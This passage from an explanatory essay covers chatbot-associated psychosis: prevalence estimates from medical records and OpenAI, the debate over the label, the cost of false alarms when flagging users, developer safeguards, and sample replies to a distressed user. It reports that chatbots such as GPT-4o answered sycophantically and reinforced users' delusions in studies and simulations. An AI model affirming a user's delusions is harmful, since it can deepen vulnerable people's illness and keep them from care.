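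Two groups have searched medical records for more cases. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked at an American medical centre for patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish search for any psychiatric harm linked to chatbot use, and PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports how many of the Danish cases involved delusions. The last estimate in the table, for ChatGPT users, comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025).

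| Whom the researchers counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American patients in mental health care, December 2022 to April 2026 | Psychosis that worsened with chatbot use | 28 of 215,712 (0.013%) |
| Danish psychiatric patients | Apparent harm from chatbot use | 38 of nearly 54,000 (0.07%) |
| The same Danish patients | Worsened delusions | 11 of nearly 54,000 (0.02%) |
| ChatGPT users in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |

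ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. Bergson and colleagues write that their own figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but the two measure different things. Theirs is the share of patients whose notes, over more than three years, mention a chatbot making psychosis worse, while OpenAI's is the share of users who show possible signs in a single week, whatever the reason.

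OpenAI's figure can't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. If 3 in 1,000 users had a psychotic illness before they first used ChatGPT, that would be 2.4 million people, over four times OpenAI's estimate. The estimate could therefore be accurate whether ChatGPT had caused no cases or thousands. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that the company calls its numbers rough, and nobody outside it has checked them.

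Medical records also can't show how often chatbots make patients worse. They probably miss many cases, because a clinician has to learn about the chatbot and write it down. They may also include patients who got worse while using a chatbot but not because of it. In the American study, 24 of the 28 cases appeared in the notes after the release of GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, but by then more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of the problem.

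Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and triggered new ones in only three, who had previously been healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients who had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. People may be most vulnerable early in an illness, when neither they nor their families know what is happening. If so, users may tell an assistant about the belief before they tell any doctor.

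### Whether "AI psychosis" is a useful term

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for and against recognising a distinct condition. A name could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots as they ask about drugs, and it would give researchers shared criteria for counting cases. A name also puts pressure on developers. In December 2025, American state attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding protection from "sycophantic and delusional" output.

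Nielsen and Osler think the term lumps together people who need different treatment. A delusion about a chatbot can occur in schizophrenia, in bipolar disorder or in an episode that passes within weeks, and a doctor can't tell which from the chatbot's involvement alone. They also object to "AI-induced psychosis", arguing that nobody would call an episode "job loss psychosis" merely because it followed a dismissal. People who fear the label may hide what is happening to them from those who could help.

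The two sides are closer than this suggests. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because it doesn't assert a cause, and Nielsen and Osler grant that the catchier term has political uses. It seems reasonable for doctors to ask about chatbot use without treating it as a diagnosis. The label would be of little use to Leah anyway, because her belief is about the news and her neighbours.

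### Why more evidence may not help

Participants in the debunking experiments weren't selected for psychosis, so the results don't show how a person with a delusion would respond. There are also reasons to expect a different response. If Leah's belief rests on a sense that everything around her has changed, an article about how newsrooms work doesn't address that sense. She can also treat each new source as part of the plot, and a long reply gives her more sources to suspect.

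Scientific American reports that Morrin advises relatives not to judge the person or challenge the belief head-on, since this can lead to defensiveness and distrust. Relatives shouldn't endorse the belief either, but they can encourage breaks from the chatbot. An assistant can still agree with Leah that she is scared and hasn't slept, even though they disagree about the news.

Attending to the fear may even weaken the belief. Bokhari and colleagues cite research in which therapy that reduced patients' worry also reduced their persecutory delusions. Therapy can also use evidence. In one published case, a patient with a delusion about the internet worked with a clinician to test the belief's predictions online, and the test disconfirmed it. But unlike a chatbot talking to Leah at four in the morning, the clinician knew the patient, could choose when to run the test, and could stop if it went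 badly.

### Signs in text, and the cost of a false alarm

An assistant can't see Leah's face or hear how fast she talks. It can notice what she writes about:

- events or broadcasts that refer to her personally, such as coded messages or a mission
- familiar people whom she thinks someone has replaced
- nights without sleep, or food and water she avoids because of the belief
- work, friends or family she has given up
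- a plan to confront somebody, to escape or to hurt herself

None of these signs proves illness. Someone may be sleeping badly because they have a new baby, or feel targeted because they have a stalker. Changes over time are more revealing, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes how disrupted sleep, withdrawal from people and a narrowing focus on the chatbot can precede a crisis. The signs can also be faint. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites simulations in which chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions when the user only hinted at them than when the user stated them openly.

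If developers make an assistant sensitive enough to catch faint signs, it will mostly flag people who are well. OpenAI estimates that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people per million correctly and 9,993 by mistake, so about 6% of its flags would be correct. That share would be much higher among users who write both that the news is about them and that they have stopped sleeping.

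Misjudging whether a user is ill does harm. If Martin writes that all the war footage is AI and gets the number of a crisis line, he will feel insulted, and he may conclude that the company treats disagreement as madness. The best way to avoid this is to begin with a reply that would be reasonable for any user, such as "Do you mean that the app picks stories to suit you, or that someone is making them for you?" An ordinary sceptic can answer that without taking offence. The assistant can save direct talk of doctors for users who mention danger, lost sleep or serious trouble managing their lives.

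### What developers have done

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. After updating ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, it estimated that replies that broke its guidelines became 65% less common in conversations suggesting psychosis or mania. On an automated test of such conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o.

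These results are encouraging but hard to combine. We can't tell from a 65% fall how many bad replies remain. On the automated test, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a much larger improvement than the clinicians found, but the clinicians compared the model with a different predecessor. OpenAI has also added a safety test for conversations with signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania.

Outside tests have found worse results. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a study in which Elaine Shen and colleagues sent three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones, and two clinicians rated the replies. All three versions often answered the psychotic messages inappropriately or only partly appropriately, though a paid GPT-5 version did better than the free product. The researchers said a good response should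 recognise the problem, avoid reinforcing it, acknowledge urgency and offer resources.

Those were single messages, but the technology news site 404 Media reported on simulated conversations of 116 turns with a user called Lee, who became more and more delusional. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest. Developers have since released newer models, but the results show that a chatbot doesn't have to get worse as a conversation gets longer.

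Other safeguards involve people. According to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*, the company expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. OpenAI has since introduced the feature, which alerts the contact that the user may need support. This could help Leah if she chose someone before she fell ill. If she now thinks that person is an actor, an alert might frighten her further.

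### Replying to Leah

Suppose Leah writes, "I've hardly slept for three nights. The news is being generated for me. The presenter used a word I'd said in my kitchen, and the people on my street are actors. Can you go through tonight's bulletin and tell me which parts they made?"

An agreeable assistant might reply, "That's a striking coincidence, and you're right to look for patterns. Let's go through the bulletin together." The assistant would be accepting that there are parts to find, and looking for them would keep her awake.

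A reply written for Martin would list six other outlets with the same stories and explain what it would cost to hire a street full of actors. Even if all of this were true, it would probably start an argument about the outlets. A third poor reply would be "You are showing signs of psychosis. Please contact a crisis line." She might need help, but the assistant can't diagnose her, and this reply ignores everything she has said.

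A better reply would be: "That sounds frightening, and three nights with hardly any sleep would make it harder to cope with. I don't think the news is being made for you, or that your neighbours are actors. I'd rather not search the bulletin for hidden parts, because I think that would keep you up and make the fear worse. Are you safe right now? Is there someone you trust who could come over or talk on the phone? Losing this much sleep is a good reason to see a doctor today."

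Nobody has tested this reply in a trial, but it follows the clinical advice. The assistant states its disagreement in one sentence, because otherwise she could think it shared her belief. It leaves out how common deepfakes are, because mentioning that, though accurate, would sound like confirmation. She can accept sleep as a reason to see a doctor without giving up the belief, and a doctor can look for causes that an assistant can't see, such as drugs or a physical illness.

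Leah might answer, "You would say that. They wrote you." If the assistant followed the steps for Martin, it would ask what evidence could change her mind, but that would only restart the argument. The assistant could instead write, "We see that differently, and I don't think arguing about it will help you tonight. You've told me you're scared and exhausted, and I'd like you to have some company. Who did you feel comfortable with before this started?"

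Leah writes, "My sister, but I think they've replaced her." The assistant shouldn't insist that she turn to her sister. It can suggest a doctor or a crisis line instead, and ask directly whether she has thought about hurting herself or feels she has to protect herself from her sister. If she says yes to either, or if she has stopped drinking fluids, it should tell her to call emergency services now and give her country's number.

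Her first message might instead have been, "It's as if everyone is acting. I know they aren't, but the feeling won't stop." The assistant could then tell her that this sounds like derealisation, that many people have it briefly, and that a doctor can help if it lasts or gets in the way of her life. It should say "sounds like" because it still can't diagnose her.

If Leah comes back the next night with another bulletin, the assistant can answer briefly and ask whether she has slept and whether she has spoken to anyone. It can also offer to help her write down what she wants to tell the doctor, in her own words, including the part about the presenter.
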